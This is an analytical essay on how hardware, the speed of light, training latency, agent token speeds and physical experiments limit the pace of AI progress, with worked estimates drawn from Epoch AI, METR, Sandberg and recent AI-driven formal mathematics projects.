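Software progress depends partly on hardware, because some methods greatly improve efficiency only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that discovered the method but could not get more chips would miss most of the benefit. Davidson expects scale dependence to have little effect on estimates of software progress, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

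Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

By this formula, 900 times as much mental labour with no extra compute would speed up software progress about 42-fold, which would still be a dramatic change.

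### Does the physical reality of computation rule out AGI?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do everything a person can, have forgotten that computers are physical objects. He says that moving data takes a lot of time and energy, that steady gains in capability require exponentially more resources, and that graphics chips have little room left to improve. He attributes most of their improvement since about 2018 to one-off changes such as smaller number formats.

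The figures for Rubin support much of this. It is hardly more efficient than the H100 on 16-bit numbers, and the gain from switching to 4-bit numbers is one that chipmakers can't repeat many times.

The point about exponential resources is also sound. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, the best models have been improving by 0.55 units a year. If software stopped improving, compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, every year to maintain that pace. A 200-fold gain in chip efficiency would sustain it for less than two years. With software improving sixfold a year, compute has to grow only about 4.5-fold a year. Dettmers's argument is therefore much stronger if software progress is about to slow down, which the physics of chips does not imply.

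Two readers raise other objections in replies to Dettmers's post. One points out that the post ignores analog hardware such as memristors, which store a value as an electrical resistance and can compute with it in place. Such hardware might be orders of magnitude more efficient, and the CMOS ceiling does not apply to it. The other notes that a brain runs on about 40 watts (the usual figure is closer to 20), while the best AI systems need megawatts.

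I think the second reply refutes the claim that physics rules out AGI, because a brain is a physical object with general intelligence. But the reply doesn't show that engineers can build an equivalent.

The efficiency gap may also be smaller than it looks. Forethought's 10²⁴ operations, spread over 30 years, come to about 10¹⁵ per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule for a 20-watt brain. Rubin's 1.5 × 10¹³ per joule is within a factor of four of that, and the one-gigawatt data centre would perform as many operations per second as about 14 million brains. Estimates of the brain's computing rate vary by orders of magnitude, so these comparisons are very rough.

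AI capabilities have kept improving since the post appeared in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are mainly a software change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

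## How much does the speed of light slow a computer spread over space?

Light travels about 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of a processor that runs at 1.83 GHz, a typical speed for an AI chip. If the processor needs data from ten metres away, it waits at least 120 cycles for the signal to travel there and back. How much this slows the whole computer depends on how often its parts have to wait for one another. Some tasks are almost unaffected when split between continents, while others slow down when split between rooms.

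Demmel, in *How fast can a serial computer be?*, imagines a machine that performs 10¹² operations a second, one after another, and fetches a new piece of data for each. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in the time each operation takes. A terabyte of memory would therefore have to fit in a square 0.3 millimetres across, with each piece of data in a space about the size of a small atom. Present AI chips perform tens of thousands of times as many operations per second as this machine, but only because they do most of them in parallel.

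### From a chip to Mars

The table gives the shortest possible delays over various distances if signals travel at 10% of the speed of light on a chip, two thirds of it in optical fibre, and full speed through space. The last two columns show how long the return delay would feel to a mind running 10,000 or a million times faster than a human.

| Route | One way | Return | Return, at 10,000 times human speed | Return, at a million times human speed |
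|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 1 nanosecond | 2 nanoseconds | 20 microseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Across a data hall (100 m) | 0.5 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 10 milliseconds | 1 second |
| To a satellite 550 km overhead | 1.8 milliseconds | 3.7 milliseconds | 37 seconds | 1 hour |
| Across North America (4,000 km of fibre) | 20 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
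| Across the Atlantic (5,600 km of fibre) | 28 milliseconds | 56 milliseconds | 9 minutes | 16 hours |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 7 hours | 30 days |
| To Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 weeks | 12 years |
| To Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 45 minutes | 10 months | 85 years |

Real delays are somewhat longer, because cables don't run straight and the equipment that relays signals adds delay. From Sand to Superintelligence's *Latency Is Cognition* puts a transatlantic round trip on the public internet at about 80 milliseconds. Roughly 70% of that is the time light takes to travel the distance through glass fiber, so better equipment could not shorten the trip by much.

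To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, slightly faster than an airliner. Such a mind in New York would experience a wait of at least ten hours for an answer from London.

### Which work tolerates delay?

Suppose that each part of a machine works alone for a time w, then waits a time d for results from elsewhere. It spends a fraction

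w / (w + d)

of its time working. With the 40-millisecond return delay across North America, a part that needs an answer after every millisecond of work is busy 2.4% of the time. One that works alone for a minute is busy 99.9% of the time.

Engineers call work loosely coupled if its parts rarely need each other's results, and tightly coupled if they need them constantly. A thousand copies of an AI model that each check a different proof are loosely coupled, as is a copy that does an hour of research before it reports back. A weather simulation is tightly coupled, because the air in each region affects the neighbouring regions at every step. Competition can also make distance matter. Trading firms pay to keep their computers next to a stock exchange's computers, since an order that arrives a few microseconds late may miss the price.

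Reorganizing the work can make it less tightly coupled. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in ten rounds would take at least 200 milliseconds if every round sent partial sums across North America. A single processor doing one addition per cycle would finish in under a microsecond. If half the numbers were on each coast, the computers on each coast could add their half first and then send one total across, which would take 20 milliseconds. No arrangement can avoid that crossing if the answer depends on numbers from both coasts.

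Another approach is to copy data in advance, so that a very fast mind can read from a nearby library instead of requesting each page from another continent. The time this copying takes depends mainly on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. Extra cables can increase bandwidth, but they don't reduce the delay before a signal arrives. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, quotes the network engineer David Clark as saying that money can cure bandwidth problems but can't remove delays set by the speed of light.

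### How large can a fast mind be?

Sandberg's paper is about "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets or larger. It compares delays in different systems with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time),

which is the number of steps one part of the system could take while a signal crosses the whole. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, carries signals at about 100 metres per second and has a cycle time of about a millisecond, so S is about 1. For the microprocessors of 1999, S was between 0.001 and 0.01. Sandberg's later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, estimates about 0.3 for a processor with nanosecond cycles.

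The human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of a tenth of a second or more. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so Sandberg concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be about that large before delays slowed it down. The maximum size shrinks as the mind speeds up, to 3 kilometres at 10,000 times human speed, 30 metres at a million times, and 3 centimetres at a billion times.

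These limits apply to a mind whose parts must all stay synchronized, but a larger mind could be organized in layers. Sandberg points out that human brains work this way. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, slower systems act when needed, and people still experience themselves as a single mind. A planet-sized mind could have many more layers, with small groups of processors making quick decisions and the whole mind making slower ones.

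One of Sandberg's imaginary computers, Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its parts switch in about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), so only parts within about 0.3 millimetres of each other could stay synchronized, and a signal between distant parts would take up to 40 billion switching steps. Another, Uranos, is a swarm of computers around the Sun at the Earth's distance. Its average internal delay is 11 minutes, much longer than Zeus's, but it collects so much sunlight that it could erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits per second.

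Making a computer denser doesn't necessarily lower S. Sandberg also describes a ball of quark matter about 100 kilometres in size. It is far smaller than Zeus, but its parts would switch so fast that its S would be about 3 × 10²⁰, compared with 4 × 10¹⁰ for Zeus.

Heat may limit a computer's size before signal delay does. If a sphere loses heat only by radiating it from its surface, its maximum radius is inversely proportional to the heat produced per cubic metre. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a solid ball of processors that gave off 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of only 29 centimetres, even if it ran at 3,600 kelvin, a temperature at which ordinary matter melts. Slower reversible processors would allow a much larger ball. At 3% of full speed, one design gives off about a thousandth as much heat, which raises its maximum radius from 470 metres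 to 470 kilometres. Because each step takes longer, parts that are farther apart can also stay synchronized.

Some people have concluded from delays like these that very fast civilizations would lose interest in the outside world. They argue that a message between continents would seem to take as long as a letter did before the telegraph, so groups in different places would develop separate cultures, and that space travel would seem endless. The argument about separate cultures seems reasonable if the groups have to communicate often. The conclusion about space is much weaker, because a mind that could wait, pause or run more slowly would not have to find a long journey tedious. A single expansionist group could also settle other planets, whatever the rest preferred. Sandberg replies that a civilization organized in layers could, as a whole, find the universe moving at a convenient speed,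 even if its individual members found it frozen.

### The latency wall

Training a large AI model combines tightly and loosely coupled work. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked out how delays limit how large a model anyone can train in a fixed time.

A language model learns by processing text in batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The next batch can't start until this update is finished. Within a batch, the model's layers also run one after another, because each layer needs the output of the one before.

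Chips can divide this work in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips processes a different part of the batch, and the groups combine their results once per batch. In pipeline parallelism, different chips handle different layers, like stations on an assembly line. Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication because it divides each matrix multiplication among many chips, which have to combine their results before the next multiplication can begin.

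Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a short derivation of the limit:

1. A widely used rule, the Chinchilla scaling law, recommends training a model with N parameters on about 20N tokens of text.
2. With B tokens per batch, training takes 20N/B updates, one after another.
3. Each update requires a forward pass through the layers to make predictions and a backward pass to work out the corrections. With two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, this makes 4 × n_layer multiplications in series.
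4. Each multiplication takes at least a time t_latency, however many chips share it.
5. All the updates have to fit into the training time, t_train.

It follows that

N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × n_layer × t_latency).

Epoch AI uses a latency of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. Each update then takes at least 480 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allows about 1.8 billion updates. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 120N² FLOP, or about 2 × 10³¹ for the largest model.

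Adding chips cannot get a training run past this limit, called the latency wall, because the chips would spend their time waiting. A shortage of bandwidth is less serious. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, in one typical case, eight times as many chips would still do about four times as much work, with each chip busy half as often.

Bandwidth starts to cause trouble much earlier, however. They estimated that three-month runs on the H100 chips of 2023 would begin to lose efficiency above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The figure for the older A100 was 3 × 10²⁸. The H100 does arithmetic much faster than the A100, but its memory and network connections did not improve as much, so it runs short of data sooner.

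Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, much farther than the width of a data hall, so most of this latency is an engineering limit. About half of the latency allows for the time a chip needs to start and finish even a very small multiplication, which took 4.5 microseconds in tests on an A100. The rest allows for communication between chips.

The wall is very sensitive to latency, because the number of operations grows with the square of N. Cutting latency to a tenth would raise the wall a hundredfold, to 2 × 10³³ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this cut was perhaps the most that technology like today's could achieve, since the reduced latency, 0.9 microseconds, is only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own main memory. Progress has also been slow. Epoch AI found that latency had improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

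Latency has hardly mattered so far. Falcon-180B, a large model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 chips, and each matrix multiplication took about a millisecond, over a hundred times the minimum that latency allows. Latency would limit only much larger runs, which would have to divide each multiplication into far smaller pieces to finish on time.

### Ways round the wall

The simplest way to raise this limit is to train for longer. Training for nine months instead of three would allow nine times as many operations. But a developer that trains for too long misses out on better chips and algorithms developed in the meantime, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

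Larger batches would help more, since doubling the batch size quadruples the number of operations possible. The difficulty is that a batch is a sample of text, used to estimate how to adjust the parameters. Beyond a certain size, a larger sample adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula in which the improvement per update is proportional to

1 / (1 + b_noise / B),

where b_noise is roughly the batch size at which returns start to diminish. At that size, an update achieves half the greatest possible improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times the computation brings only 1.8 times the progress.

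b_noise increases as models get better, because a better model makes smaller errors, which take more text to detect reliably. The result depends heavily on how fast the useful batch size grows, which nobody knows exactly. Under the most favourable assumptions in the paper, the wall could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ operations. A run that large would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so latency would no longer be the main problem.

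Models with fewer but wider layers would also help, because the multiplications within a layer can run in parallel. Halving the number of layers has the same effect on the wall as doubling the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found surprisingly little research on how much using fewer, wider layers would harm a model's performance.

Developers could also reduce the number of updates by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI considers this an unlikely solution because the model would learn less from the same amount of computation. Training on more tokens per parameter makes the problem worse, and at 40 tokens the formula gives a wall half as high.

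A more radical change is to synchronize less often. Groups of chips could each train their own copy of the model for many steps and then combine the copies, instead of sharing every update. They would need far fewer messages, but the copies would diverge, and combining them might lose some of what they had learned. Each group would also still have to do its own multiplications in series. The method would speed up training only if the combined copies learned substantially more in a given time than one copy would.

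### Training across distant sites

Developers can spread a training run over several cities by keeping the tightly coupled work inside each site and using data parallelism between sites. The sites then need to communicate only once per batch, rather than after every multiplication.

In a study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI calculated the delay for an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connecting major data centres across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and combining the results takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, a size OpenAI is rumoured to have used for GPT-4, the run could perform about 6 × 10³¹ operations.

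That is three times as high as the wall for a single site, despite the much greater distances. Each update takes about 25 times as long as the 4.3 milliseconds calculated above, but the batches are 15 times larger and the run lasts more than three times as long. These estimates depend strongly on batch size. Epoch AI estimates that the wall on modern hardware is between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations.

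Bandwidth between sites is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, combining the results through one leading network switch of 2024 would take about 5 seconds, some 45 times as long as the delay from distance. This would limit the 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Adding switches and fibres would raise the limit at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI therefore expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

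Developers already train models in this way. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 are among the models trained on several clusters of chips. Clusters can be close together, so this doesn't prove that training works across a continent. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run that would use spare capacity from 23 gas power plants. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect the data centres beside the plants. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel that length of fibre.

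At present sizes, such delays are small compared with the time each update takes. A run of 10²⁶ operations with 60-million-token batches needs about 300,000 updates under the Chinchilla rule. If the run lasts 100 days, each update takes about 28 seconds, and a 110-millisecond delay adds only 0.4% to that time.

Companies have also proposed data centres in orbit, where solar panels could get almost constant sunlight. The speed of light would not be a serious obstacle to training there. A signal would take 3.3 microseconds to travel between satellites a kilometre apart, which is within the 9 microseconds already used to calculate the latency wall. Even between satellites on opposite sides of the Earth, linked by lasers around a ring 550 kilometres up, a signal would take only about 73 milliseconds.

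Bandwidth could be a much bigger problem in orbit. The exchange that takes 5 seconds through a switch on the ground would take about 43 minutes over a laser link carrying 100 gigabits per second. An orbital data centre would need either many fast links or work that rarely requires its satellites to communicate. Answering separate users' questions would suit it better than training one large model.

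### How close is present training to the wall?

According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them at least 200,000 times below the wall. The largest data centres could support much bigger runs. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100 chips. At that pace it would reach about 1.3 million by December 2026. That many chips, running at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in three months.

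This is within a factor of five of the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to fall, but about 5,000 times below the wall. If computing power kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would reach the wall in another seven years.

A run of 2 × 10³¹ operations in three months would take about 180 gigawatts, even at the peak efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin chips on 4-bit numbers. That is more than a third of the average electricity output of the United States in 2023, which Epoch AI gives as 477 gigawatts. With 16-bit numbers, the run would need about three times the country's output. Chips near the wall would also be idle much of the time, so the run would need even more power.

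## How fast does AI work now on tasks that need no physical experiment?

In 2026, teams of AI agents finished mathematical projects in days or weeks that would probably have taken human teams years. Much of the gain came from running many agents at once, day and night. A single agent also works faster than a person, but by a much smaller factor, partly because a language model must generate its reasoning one token at a time.

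### One token at a time

A language model chooses each token by passing the text so far through all its layers. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. But when it reads a prompt, it already has every token, so it can process thousands of them in parallel.

When a model writes a single answer, memory usually sets the pace. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its main memory, and it has to do so again for every token. The time per token is therefore at least

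bytes of parameters used / bytes read per second.

Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. If a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, stored as one byte each, fetching them takes 15 milliseconds, which allows 67 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes only about a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip has time to apply each parameter to many other users' requests before it fetches the next.

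Engineers can speed up a single answer in several ways. Eight chips can each hold an eighth of the parameters and read their shares at the same time, but they must exchange results after each multiplication. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Some companies make chips that keep the parameters beside the arithmetic circuits. One of them, Cerebras, reported in November 2024 that it had run the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, at 969 tokens a second.

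Agents in large teams seem to run more slowly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents solved the problem in 88 hours, using 130 billion output tokens. If all of them ran throughout, each averaged 41 tokens a second, including any time spent waiting for tools. The table converts tokens to words at the rate used earlier for Erdil's figures (50 tokens to 20 words), which gives fewer words per token than is usual for English prose.

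| | Words per second |
|---|---|
| A quick typist | 1 |
| Ordinary speech | 2.5 |
| Silent reading | 4 |
| An agent in OpenAI's run, on average | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 on Cerebras chips (2024) | 390 |

An agent that writes 16 times as fast as a typist may not finish a job 16 times as fast, because it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to decide on one line of code, while a person doesn't type out every thought.

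### Three mathematical projects

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AI agents can therefore propose a step, test it and try again without waiting for anything outside the computer.

| Project | Agents | Time | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | Choosing problems, moving agents between them, sharing results between groups |
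| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 11 days | Occasional high-level instructions |
| Formal classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Staff directed the agents |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth outside force can push a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that this could happen and others to prove that it could not. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A person would need about 400 years of nonstop reading to finish everything the agents wrote. Axios' *OpenAI's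 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Claude's task was to rewrite Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check every step. According to Anthropic, Claude proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems, or one every half a minute, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. It used about six billion output tokens. If 48 agents ran throughout, each wrote about 130 tokens a second. Human input consisted of remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

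The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's agents turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. People had a larger role here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and shows the blueprint given to the agents at the start. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, including a faulty argument that the formal proof had to bypass.

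### How much faster than a human team?

The Navier–Stokes result is hard to compare with human work. The question had been open for about 90 years, but nobody had worked on it full-time for that whole period. OpenAI also had help choosing its target, since it started after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had already suggested using an outside force to make the equations break down. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then spent about a year on this approach, with help from Anthropic's models, before they solved the version without viscosity in August. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped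 improve its models.

Fermat's Last Theorem allows a better estimate, because a human project with the same goal began in 2024 under Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London. Anthropic says only that people expected the work to take years. Suppose that it would have taken five people five years, each working 1,800 hours a year, and that 48 agents ran without a break. Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, and this speed-up has three parts:

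1. **More workers.** Forty-eight agents are 9.6 times as many as five people.
2. **Longer hours.** A year has 8,766 hours, 4.9 times as many as a person works.
3. **Faster work.** The remaining factor is 166 / (9.6 × 4.9), or about 3.5. Each agent did as much in an hour as a person would have done in three and a half.

The first factor comes from parallel copies. The other two also apply to serial work, since a single agent would still work at night. Together, those two make serial work about 17 times faster, so a chain of reasoning that takes a person 17 days would take an agent about one day.

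These numbers are rough. The total speed-up would be about 100 if the human project lasted three years, and about 330 if it lasted ten. With ten people instead of five, the first factor would halve and the third would double to 7. Claude's proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and a human team would probably have written a much shorter one. But Buzzard judged Claude's proof robust enough for others to build on.

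### Why the proofs divided so well

Formal proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents. If theorem B depends on theorem A, then once A has been stated, one agent can prove B by assuming A is true while another is still proving A. Agents therefore don't have to prove a long chain of theorems one at a time.

Agents working on a large proof still need a way to keep track of its parts. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps a map of which statements depend on which, so agents can see what to prove next. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which reduces the time agents spend waiting for Lean to process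 their work.

The Navier–Stokes agents had no existing proof to divide up, so OpenAI had many of them try different approaches. A single agent writing at 41 tokens a second would have needed 100 years to produce as much text as the team did. But a lone agent that chose the right approach early could have skipped most of that text, so the team may have been less than 10,000 times as fast as one agent. If 10,000 agents made independent attempts at random, picking the best attempt would add only about 13 bits of optimization (log₂ 10,000). The agents did better than that by sharing what they learned.

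The run also had at least one long serial step. If the agents working on the problem without viscosity started with the first group, their 50 hours took up more than half of the 88. Extra agents on Navier–Stokes would not have made that solution arrive any sooner. (If most of the 10,000 agents started only after it arrived, they wrote about 95 tokens a second each, not 41.)

The distance between the agents hardly affected their speed. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so each agent worked for roughly 8 to 20 minutes per message. Spreading them across North America would have added 40 milliseconds to each exchange.

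### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has about an even chance of completing. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model worked for 27 hours, or that it did 27 hours of work in less time.

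METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The time the model takes does not appear in the formula. If two models solved the same tasks, and one took a minute over each while the other took a day, they would have the same horizon.

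METR also requires a task's length to come from its difficulty rather than from repetition. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand copies of a model could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Longer horizons therefore show that models can manage longer chains of dependent steps, but they don't measure how quickly models complete them.

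Human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. But the doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

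METR reports that when agents succeed, they are typically "several times faster" than people. This is mainly because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up, though many also write code faster. METR doesn't publish exact times because these depend heavily on the company running the model and on how the agent is set up. The factor of 3.5 estimated for the Fermat project fits METR's description, but it is weak evidence because it depends on a guess about team size.

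METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Researchers randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how long people would take without AI.

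Some tasks that need no physical experiment are still hard for AI, however fast it runs. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Unlike a proof in Lean, a test design has no automatic check that lets an agent find its own mistakes.

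### How far from a physical limit?

Limited arithmetic capacity explains little of the 88 hours. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token performs about 10¹¹ operations per token, so 130 billion tokens take 1.3 × 10²² operations. The one-gigawatt data centre described earlier could do that in about a second at its peak rate. OpenAI's model may be much larger, and agents also process everything they read. But even a thousand times as many operations would take that data centre only a quarter of an hour, if it could do them all in parallel.

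The serial steps take longer, though their minimum time is still far below present times. Erdil's 100-layer model does 200 matrix multiplications in a row for each token. This estimate assumes that every parameter already sits beside the circuit that uses it. In each multiplication, adding up 16,384 products in pairs takes 14 rounds, or 10 nanoseconds at one round per clock tick of an A100 chip. Sending the results across a machine one metre wide, at two thirds of the speed of light, takes another 5 nanoseconds. A token would then take 3 microseconds, so the model could write about 330,000 tokens a second, 8,000 times the average in OpenAI's run. This limit applies to one design, and a smaller machine with faster switches could beat it.

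Generating tokens faster would help less with work that people have to check. For example, when METR evaluates a model, it runs the model about 1,000 times, which should take around a day. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repairs, and several people review any run in which the model may have cheated. If the runs take one day out of seven, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup from an infinitely fast model to a factor of 1.17.

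## How long do physical experiments take, and what sets their length?

Physical experiments take anywhere from minutes to decades. That time is spent on the process under study, preparation and measurement, queues and logistics, and required steps such as safety reviews. Physics and biology mostly limit the process itself. The other three often take longer, but people can usually shorten them.

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LabApprentice*, timed the parts of one experiment. They had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 control a robot arm that made two samples of a hydrogel, a soft material that conducts electricity, and measured their resistance. Leaving out time spent waiting for the human operator, this took 3 hours 39 minutes:

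- Fixed waits, mostly two hours of gentle heating, took 2 hours 1 minute.
- Claude's thinking and programming, together with the arm's movements, took 1 hour 28 minutes.
- Instrument readings and other tools took 10 minutes.

If thinking and movement had taken no time, the experiment would still have lasted 2 hours 11 minutes, a speedup of only 1.7 times.

Claude also repeated four simpler tasks, keeping the programs it had written. The last run of each took 22% to 59% less time than the first, not counting fixed waits. In a pouring task, thinking and programming fell from 18 minutes to 6, while the arm's movements fell only from about 3 minutes to 2.5. (Xu and colleagues ran each condition once, so the figures are rough.)

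### From minutes to decades

| Experiment | Typical time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| One division of the gut bacterium *E. coli* | 20 minutes at best | Growth |
| Making and testing a hydrogel with a robot arm | 3 hours 39 minutes | Heating, thinking and movement |
| Making a protein in a cell-free mixture | 20 hours | The reaction |
| A mouse pregnancy | 3 weeks | Growth |
| Making an advanced computer chip | About 3 months | Hundreds of steps in a fixed order, with queues between them |
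| Testing whether a chemical causes cancer in mice | 18 months to 2 years | Ageing and the growth of tumours |
| Seeing a planet with a one-year orbit pass its star three times | 2 years | The orbit |
| A late-stage drug trial | 1 to 4 years | Recruiting patients and following their illness |
| The Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | 14 years | Construction |

At the Large Hadron Collider, each proton collision is over almost instantly, so preparation takes up nearly all the time. After the first beam in 2008, physicists needed almost four more years to collect and analyse enough collisions to announce the discovery of the Higgs boson.

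### Which parts can people shorten?

A single *E. coli* cell takes 6 hours 40 minutes to become a million cells in ideal conditions, because it needs 20 doublings of 20 minutes each. More equipment lets a lab grow more colonies at once, but it doesn't make each colony grow faster. If the question doesn't depend on the species, a biologist could save time by using *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium that divides about every 10 minutes.

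Experimenters can speed up many reactions with heat, but astronomers cannot speed up an orbit. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every extra 10 °C. A test of how a drug deteriorates in storage would therefore run about 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as fast at 40 °C as at 25 °C. Too much heat, however, causes changes that would never happen in normal storage.

Preparation and measurement are mostly engineering problems. Preparation can be very slow the first time. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that spent more than a year getting a mobile robot to work with ordinary laboratory instruments. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), Hur and Lee suggest that an AI could replace some slow measurements with quick ones. For example, a hardness test can predict the strength of a metal within one family of alloys, although it misses hidden pores that would make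 the metal break. The AI would order the slow test only when its prediction was uncertain. Hur and Lee have not yet reported results from this plan.

Queues get longer as a laboratory gets busier. In the simplest mathematical model, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a job that needs a machine for an average of s hours takes an average of

s / (1 − u)

hours including the wait, where u is the fraction of the time that the machine is in use. At 50% use a one-hour job takes two hours, and at 90% it takes ten. A laboratory that keeps its machines busy gets the most throughput for its money, but each experiment has a longer latency.

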